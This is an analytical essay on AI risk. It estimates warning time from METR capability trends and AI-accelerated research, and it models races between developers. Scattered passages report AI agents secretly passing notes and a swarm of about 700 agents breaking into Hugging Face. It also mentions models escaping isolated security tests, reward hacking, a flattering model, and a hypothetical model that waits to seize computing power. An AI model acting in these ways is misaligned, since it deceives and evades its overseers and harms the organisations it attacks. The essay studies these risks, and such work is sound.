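The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how engineers learn from failures and how that learning can go wrong. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying the type, and engineers modified the aircraft to deal with every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples. Investigators then put a whole aircraft in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin, as flying would, until the metal tore from fatigue. In De Havilland's own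 fatigue tests before the crashes, a test section had survived many thousands of simulated flights. But the company had first subjected that section to unusually high pressure, which strengthened its metal in a way that did not happen in ordinary aircraft. Designers of later airliners used the inquiry's findings.

So even in aviation, the first correction addressed the wrong cause and the test misled the people who ran it. The industry still learned, because each mistake killed a limited number of people and left others to investigate. AI developers could not learn this way if the first failure were large enough to prevent an inquiry. Inspection may also be less reliable for AI, because training a model against the signs inspectors look for may make its faults harder to find, whereas looking for fatigue cracks in metal does not hide them.

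The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the standard case of a warning that people saw and tolerated. The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. NASA first found damage to a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and found more on later flights. But the shuttle came back safely each time, and managers increasingly treated the damage as an acceptable risk. They reasoned that there was a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way through a ring. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not designed to burn at all.

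On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next day's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest on any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The commission found that the rings had suffered heat damage on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The engineers had most of this information that night, but they mainly discussed the flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

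Challenger closely resembles the AI case in two ways. People with the relevant knowledge had noticed real early failures, but the lack of harm so far was taken as evidence that the failures were harmless. The fatal launch also took place outside the range of conditions that earlier flights had covered, as the first dangerous use of an AI system would. The aftermath is mixed evidence on whether lessons carry over. NASA redesigned the joint, which caused no further accident before the shuttle retired in 2011, but it kept accepting damage that had not yet led to disaster. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing at launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster.

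The comparison is weaker in other respects. People remember Challenger because it ended badly, and engineers tolerate unexpected wear in many machines that never fail. The O-rings also gave a clearer signal than AI systems do. Engineers could measure the burnt rubber after a flight, and plotting the damage against temperature would have shown them the danger. AI developers do not yet know which variable would predict failure as temperature did. The incidents of 2026 suggest that impossible tasks and large numbers of agents working together may matter, but both ideas came from studying failures after they happened.

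## How much time does the pace of progress leave for correcting mistakes?

Seeing a fault early only helps if there is time to repair it, which is the third of the five conditions. In principle the warning time, from the first clear sign of a fault to the point of danger, comes from a simple division:

warning time = capability gap ÷ speed of progress

The capability gap is the difference in capability between the first system that shows a fault and one that could do irreversible harm because of it. If developers cross that gap in a year but need eighteen months to fix the fault, the repair will come too late, however careful they are.

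### Putting numbers into the formula

The calculation needs a unit of capability, and the most common is the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model METR had measured, reached at least 16 hours. Suppose, purely for the calculation, that a model with a wrong goal could do catastrophic damage once its horizon reached a working month, or 167 hours. That is 10.4 times 16 hours, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times, and the warning time would be 3.4 times the doubling time.

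METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Later estimates were near four months, and in January 2026 METR calculated 89 days for the period since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours, only 2.1 doublings remain before AI can complete tasks of about 170 hours, roughly a working month.

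| Doubling time | Warning time from 16 hours (spring 2026) | Warning time from 40 hours (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 14 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows whether systems become dangerous at a one-month horizon. But moving that threshold changes the result less than one might expect. A threshold of one working year, twelve times as long, would add 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at the November pace.

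The starting point is also uncertain. When METR published the 16-hour figure, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an earlier example. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its upper limit. Going from 5 to 66 hours takes 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at four months each, which is longer than the entire warning time from 16 hours at the same pace. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set with much longer tasks, which ought to help, although its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

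*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection. Dividing a gap by a speed requires a scale whose steps are all the same size, as degrees Celsius are. AI has no such scale, and a small gain on a benchmark can be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. This is a good reason not to treat the table as a measurement. The question remains, though, because even without a good scale, there will be some number of months between the first system that shows a given fault and the first that could do catastrophic harm with it.

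Finally, the formula assumes that the fault appears while the gap is still wide. Slow progress gives developers more time only if the system can't yet cause the harm when the first sign of the fault appears. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first clear sign that agents were passing notes and the break-in at Hugging Face. Slower progress would have done little to lengthen that period, because the agents that passed the notes were probably already able to carry out the attack.

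### How fast AI is improving

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether progress has sped up. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI ability, then judged each curve by how well it predicted results that came after the data used to fit it. Progress had clearly accelerated since 2023 on three of the measures: Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks; METR's time horizon; and an index of mathematics tests. The curve that predicted best was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

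Several upward-bending curves also fitted well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. This uncertainty affects estimates of warning time because a steady trend and an accelerating one can look alike over the past three years but lead to very different forecasts for the next two.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of early data for it. The difference may still be meaningful, because the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning on a huge scale.

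More recent figures roughly agree with METR's. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success. On that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule itself comes from METR's measurements.

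Naam cited the rule to attack it. He argues that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, using evidence from inside the companies. When OpenAI researchers hand their own tasks to AI agents, the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are more than 30 times as long. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

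The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same data but is more optimistic. It estimated that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Both readings can be right. Fitting the usual S-shaped curve to those two pairs of numbers, with three and six hours as typical lengths, gives a 50 per cent horizon that grew from about 55 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 17. The fit is rough because it uses only two points for each month, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that agents now finish long tasks much more often, while the length of task they can finish reliably has grown only a little.

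Which success rate matters depends on the danger. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR's spring results, complained that 50 per cent is a low bar and that current AI's real problem is reliability. He is right about a company that wants to replace an employee. But a swarm of misaligned agents does not need each member to be reliable. Suppose each of 700 agents, about the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, had a 1 per cent chance of breaking into some system. If their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got in would be above 99.9 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and failed ones alert the defenders, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the horizon at low success rates is the relevant one for this danger, and it has grown fastest.

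Naam's evidence lengthens the warning time in a different way. On OpenAI's real tasks, the 50 per cent horizon in October was about a seventeenth of the working week that METR's tasks suggest. That gap is four doublings, or about 15 months at the November pace. If catastrophe requires a system to handle the messiness of the real world for a month at a stretch, the table above is too pessimistic by roughly that much. There are two reasons not to count on all of the extra time. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they delegate as the models improved, which could hide progress if they moved on to harder ones. And METR's lengths describe how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while somebody who works on the code every day can be up to ten times faster, so part of the gap comes from measuring task length differently.

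For its update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that lacks judgement would probably rule the world badly, but it could still be very good at hacking, because attackers find out at once whether a break-in has worked, and AI improves quickly on tasks with that kind of feedback.

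### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All of these sums assume a steady pace, so they would overestimate the time available if AI were doing more and more of the work of improving AI. The end point of that trend is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. In the same document, it reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

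Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its next generation. He said that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

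A month earlier, Anthropic had publicly given a lower estimate than Amodei did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. So Amodei and Anthropic did not really contradict each other, as their estimates were close but on either side of two.

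METR then made its own estimate, for which its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, with access to results from unreleased models, data on computing power and about fifteen interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its staff. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power spent on training, was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

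This is the best evidence available, but it has large gaps. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how much the estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also thought that causes other than AI probably contributed a good deal to the acceleration of late 2025. The date at which AI became the main driver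 is therefore uncertain, and Amodei's "roughly this summer" may be as good an estimate as any other.

Others read the doubling more sceptically. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists other possible explanations: a one-time jump, benchmarks that have run out of hard questions, companies optimising for the metric, or a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not conflict with METR's finding on training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running its agents.

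METR ran a more direct test, on a small scale, in July. It asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. Two older models made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and METR estimated that a 1 per cent gain costs people about $2,500. The models tested are no longer the best, and people had already found the easy gains.

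Employees at Anthropic feel a far larger effect. In informal polls that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. But suppose they are right. If AI makes a share *f* of research work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

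1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/12)

On this simple model, AI has to do about 55 per cent of the work (*f*) for the work as a whole to go twice as fast. Making AI infinitely fast at that 55 per cent would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2 times. Raising *f* to 90 per cent, with AI no faster than before, would raise it to 5.7 times. Further acceleration therefore depends much more on AI taking over work that people still do than on AI getting quicker at the work it already does.

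People's remaining role is mostly to choose what to try. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's findings. He said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. At OpenAI, researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. One said he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

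#### Fizzle or foom

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained what would determine whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI does the research. It speeds up if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice the effort of the one before, and slows down if it takes more. He imagined a single AI researcher that needs three months to write three papers, which make its software twice as efficient, so that the same hardware can run two such researchers. The next doubling will be harder to find. If it takes four papers, the two researchers finish in two months and progress accelerates, which he calls "foom". If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows, which he calls "fizzle".

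Extending his example shows how much the pace of progress depends on that ratio. If each doubling keeps taking a third more effort than the last, as in going from three papers to four, the doublings take 3 months, 2 months, 1.3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to nine months. No real process would continue forever, but a great deal could happen in those nine months. Davidson reported that the evidence from image recognition software was borderline, with each doubling taking slightly less than twice the effort of the last. Near the dividing line of twice the effort, accelerating and slowing progress barely differ at first. If each doubling takes 1.9 times the effort of the last, software efficiency doubles 4.4 times in the first year; if it takes 2.1 times the effort, efficiency doubles 3.7 times.

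He also considered what might slow progress even with unlimited AI labour. Retraining a model from scratch takes months, but a company with much better algorithms could train for one month instead of three and lose little. He considered the strongest objection to be that experiments need computing power, though more careful planning would get more out of each experiment. He thought none of these was decisive and that software progress ten times faster than in 2023 was a real possibility. In 2026, METR found no important bottleneck likely to slow progress within twelve months, but said its view had changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident.

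Davidson worries that the burst of speed might come just when dangerous abilities are appearing and alignment methods that used to work are failing, which would give developers the least warning when they need it most. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the burst is close. He takes METR's report to mean that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Naam, looking at real tasks, thinks the influential forecasts are off by a factor of more than a hundred. Thezvi is extrapolating the speed of a company's progress on tests, and Naam the length of job an agent can be trusted with, but neither is the quantity that catastrophe depends on.

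### How long would alignment take?

Seven months of warning is ample time for some repairs but far too little for others. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Anthropic undid the habits of Claude Mythos Preview by discarding three days of training, and spent about a month rebuilding the way it reviews training environments. Those repairs dealt with particular faults, but developers were still fighting reward hacking in general ten years after researchers clearly described it in 2016.

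In 2023 Anthropic described three possible worlds, which are still a useful way to think about how hard it is to make AI safe, though the company wrote about them with much weaker models in mind. In the easy one, methods existing at the time, such as training on human judgements and Constitutional AI, are largely sufficient. In the middle one, catastrophe is a real possibility, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort that could succeed. In the hard one, people cannot control a system much more capable than they are, and the right course is not to build it. Anthropic added that the hard world might look just like the easy one until very powerful systems exist.

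The events of 2026 fit the easy world badly, since the standard methods did not keep agents from breaking into companies, but they don't show whether we are in the middle world or the hard one. Most of the dispute about warning time concerns the middle world, because developers in the easy world already have nearly enough time, and a few more months would not produce a solution in the hard one.

Developers hope to correct mistakes faster by having AI do the work. OpenAI announced in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and argues that such a system could also work as an alignment researcher. If this works, the speedup that leaves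 less warning of mistakes would also reduce the time needed to fix them.

Whether the two shrink together depends on which tasks AI is good at, and the evidence so far is discouraging. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments to train and test models. Much of the cheating described earlier came from badly built environments. The evaluations that METR's staff found useless were also a sample of alignment work, because finding out whether a model is safe requires inventing a test for it. AI is improving fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, but nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a system has the right goal. Automated research could therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment, even if a company divides it equally between them.

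On the other hand, alignment research includes plenty of ordinary engineering, such as writing monitoring software, running the same experiment on fifty versions of a model and reading millions of transcripts, and agents can now do a great deal of this. Human effort has also grown. OpenAI reports that the documented working weeks its staff spend on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, with most of the increase after the Hugging Face incident. This kind of response to a warning fits the reassuring argument, though extra staff take time to become useful.

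At the November pace, METR's time horizon would pass a working month around the middle of 2027, well before OpenAI's date for an automated researcher. The two dates measure different things, and either could slip. But a system that can do a month of original research unsupervised is roughly what one would want as an alignment researcher, and also roughly what was described as dangerous in the illustration above.

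### Does hard alignment slow progress down?

Some optimists think that commercial pressure will stop AI capability from getting far enough ahead of alignment to cause a catastrophe. They argue that customers want an assistant that does what they ask. If alignment turns out to be difficult, the next generation of models will be unreliable, companies will not be able to sell them, and progress will pause until somebody solves the problem. Decker's remark that an aligned AI is simply a capable one leads to a similar conclusion.

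The argument has some force for faults that annoy the user, but a product can be worth buying long before it is safe. For example, suppose a job takes an engineer four hours at $150 an hour, or $600. An agent attempts it for $50, and an engineer spends an hour checking the result. If the agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time and the engineer does the job by hand otherwise, the average cost is $50 + $150 + 0.54 × $600, or $524. The agent saves $76 per job on average, even though it fails more often than it succeeds.

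OpenAI's researchers behave as this calculation predicts, wanting more of the models even though they know their faults better than any customer does. In October the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used $23,000 or more, although the agents failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

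Commercial pressure also works mainly against faults that customers notice and dislike. A company loses customers if its model deletes their files, but not if the model would seize computing power once it had a good chance of keeping it, because that model behaves perfectly until then. The flattering version of GPT-4o pleased the users who tried it before release, so commercial pressure would have preserved the fault. Hard alignment will probably slow companies down when misalignment shows up as poor work, which may well be most of the time, but this gives little protection against the faults that could cause a catastrophe.

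### What extra time is worth

If warning time is too short, companies could slow development to gain more. Amodei argues for pacing, by which he means building AI at a rate that gives companies time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training altogether. He thinks this made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models, by contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

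His reason for urgency is the Hugging Face incident. The agents did little damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as AI improves. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, his worry implies that agents with horizons three to ten times longer than today's could do this. Defenders would also have better AI by then.

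His account of 2023 is partly right. A researcher who wants to know why agents conspire needs agents that can conspire. But some of the most useful results in the field came from models that were weak even for their time, including the 2022 experiments on how far a learned score can be optimised before it fails. An earlier slowdown would also have given governments and outside evaluators more time to organise, which they could have done without better models. His argument does show that a month is worth more now than it was then, since researchers can spend it studying the faults themselves.

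The warning-time formula gives a rough idea of how much developers would have to slow progress to gain an extra year or two. If the danger line is a working month, a 40-hour horizon growing at the November pace would reach it in about seven months. Adding a year would mean slowing progress by a factor of 2.6, to a doubling about every nine months, and adding two years would mean slowing it by a factor of 4.2, to a doubling every 15 months. Both are slower than the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured. If the danger line is a working year, developers could gain the same time with a much smaller slowdown, to a doubling time of about six or eight months, which is roughly the pace of the early 2020s. Amodei writes that progress would still seem fast. That is true if the line is a working year, but if it is a working month, companies would have to accept the slowest progress since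 METR's measurements began in 2019.

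## Why might a developer who sees the danger go ahead anyway?

Gaining an extra year or two might require slowing AI progress by a factor of two or four, and a company that did this would lose its place at the front unless its rivals slowed down too. A developer's response to a known fault therefore depends partly on what it expects the others to do. Even if all capable developers see the danger and none of them wants a disaster, this puts in doubt the fifth condition, that they all hold back until the fix is in place.

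### A race between teams that know the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen, using a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and complete safety scores −0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.8, which scores −0.2 and has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster.

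A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

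Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.82, it wins two-thirds of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54 despite the risk of disaster. The other team's best reply is 0.70, the first team's best reply to that is 0.62, then 0.57, and so on down to 0.5, where neither gains by going lower. Each cut raises the expected payoff of the team that makes it, but at 0.5 the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, half what it would expect if both chose complete safety.

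The general result comes from weighing up a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*. This gives

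*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if μ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. With μ still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
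| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk here, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from cutting its own safety. Lower enmity between teams reduces it, because losing to a rival matters less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing technology to reduce enmity, and encouraging mergers to reduce the number of teams.

Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When every team knows everything, the leader cuts safety just enough to make overtaking pointless. With enmity at 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety of 0.3. The second team could then win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain and gain it nothing.

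Some of these effects depend on μ, which represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 2, the risks in the top row fall to 0, 33 and 42 per cent. With μ at 6, enmity at 0.5 and teams knowing only their own capability, the risk is lower with five teams (0.5 per cent) than with two (2.1 per cent). Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

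The model shows that good intentions and a clear view of the risk are not enough. But the high figures depend on strong assumptions, especially about enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a global disaster, which few executives would say of their competitors. The model also assumes that the race has one winner, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams cannot make agreements. Some alignment work makes a product more useful, so it does not slow a company down commercially. On the other hand, Armstrong and colleagues thought that developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now publish benchmark scores for most of their models, which puts them nearer the right-hand columns.

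### One optimist is enough

Real developers have to estimate how dangerous their AI is, and their estimates differ, whereas every team in the race model knows the danger exactly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all of them care only about the common good, somebody will take the action more often than is best, because one member who judges it too favourably is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

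Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. That chance would rise to 67 per cent if commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of error to 20 per cent.

Developers' errors are probably correlated, because developers train their systems in similar ways, use similar tests and read the same research. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had models break into real organisations during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. If all five developers always made the same errors, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall to 10 per cent. If they made the same errors half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25 per cent.

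So correlated errors make it less likely that somebody releases the system, but more likely that nobody objects. When all five developers misjudge the system, no cautious developer is left to warn the others or build defences. This happens once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, and once in ten if their errors are identical. Correlated errors are safer if a single release is enough to cause a catastrophe, but independent errors may be safer if other developers could still contain the system.

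Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. For example, the five developers could agree to release a system only if a majority judged it safe. If their errors were independent, they would release the dangerous one less than 1 per cent of the time, but if their errors were identical, the figure would stay at 10 per cent. Outside evaluators therefore help most when they use different methods from the developers.

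The principle can also block something useful when the majority is wrong about it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique, quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a good reason not to apply it to every new idea, but the historical record is less relevant to a dangerous AI system, because other people could criticise, copy or undo most past unilateral acts.

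### Releasing a system known to be risky

A developer can also judge the danger correctly and still go ahead. Carlsmith argued in his 2021 report that people decide whether to deploy a system by weighing the benefits and drawbacks as they see them. The benefits can include profit, power, prestige and progress on urgent problems, and a system can be useful before anyone has made it trustworthy. Much of the harm from a failure falls on other people, so the decision-makers may give it too little weight. Competition adds pressure to deploy, and as the number of capable developers grows, so does the chance that one of them is reckless.

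A developer may go ahead because others would bear most of the damage. A hypothetical company worth $500 billion can release a system that has a 95 per cent chance of earning it $200 billion and a 5 per cent chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it expects to gain 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 500, or $165 billion. When all the damage is counted, the expected result is a loss of $810 billion. A company that cared only about its own value would release the system even if the chance of disaster were 28 per cent.

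The example fits extinction less well, because the executives and their families would die too. This gives them a strong reason for restraint, but only if they believe that the risk is real and that restraint would reduce it. A developer who expects a rival to build the system anyway may think that holding back would save nobody. One who also thinks their own company is more careful than the rival may see going ahead as the responsible choice. Several companies can each believe they are more careful than their rivals, but they cannot all be right.

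### What could hold developers back

Liability law can make developers pay for some of the harm they cause. But in the example above, the company goes ahead even though it expects to lose everything after a disaster, and no court could collect the other $19.5 trillion. Courts would also be of little use if a catastrophe left nobody to sue. Lawmakers could partly fix this by requiring developers to carry insurance, or by making them pay more than the actual damage when a small accident shows that a much larger one was possible. Developers would then have to pay for the danger while they could still change course.

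Concern for reputation also discourages recklessness, but an accident damages the reputations of other companies too. When governments turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, operators that had never had an accident lost business as well. A reckless AI company would likewise harm the whole industry while keeping most of the profit from its risks. This gives careful companies a reason to watch the others and support common rules, but the reckless company still bears only part of the damage it causes.

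Amodei hopes to use competition itself to spread safety practices. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that stays at the frontier adopts them visibly, and its rivals copy them to avoid looking worse to customers, staff and governments. In an April blog post, *Dario's weird race to the top*, Bau (2026) argued that this was working, because Anthropic had noticed a danger in its own laboratory by looking for one and had paused despite fast-growing revenue from coding agents and fierce competition with OpenAI. Bau expected investors and the national security establishment to press for a quick end to the pause, and he qualified his praise with "at least so far".

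The race model helps explain why such copying can work. If every team raises its safety by the same amount, the order of finish stays the same, so no team loses its place by following a common standard. But each team can still gain by secretly falling below the standard, so the race to the top depends on outsiders being able to see who has done so. They can check whether a company has published a safety policy much more easily than whether it has reviewed its training environments properly. The strategy also requires the careful company to stay at the frontier, which adds a competitor. In the model, going from four teams to five raises the risk from 75 to 80 per cent when enmity is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. That increase is small compared with the benefit if the newcomer persuades the others to be much more careful, but if it does not, its entry only adds risk.

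### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Governments might stop companies from racing, but they may also feel that they are in a race themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a state, usually the United States, should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task, before its rivals do. Supporters think AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant much of this at first but argue that racing would still be against the state's interest.

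They express the argument as changes in one state's payoffs:

| Stage of the argument | Neither state races | This state races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

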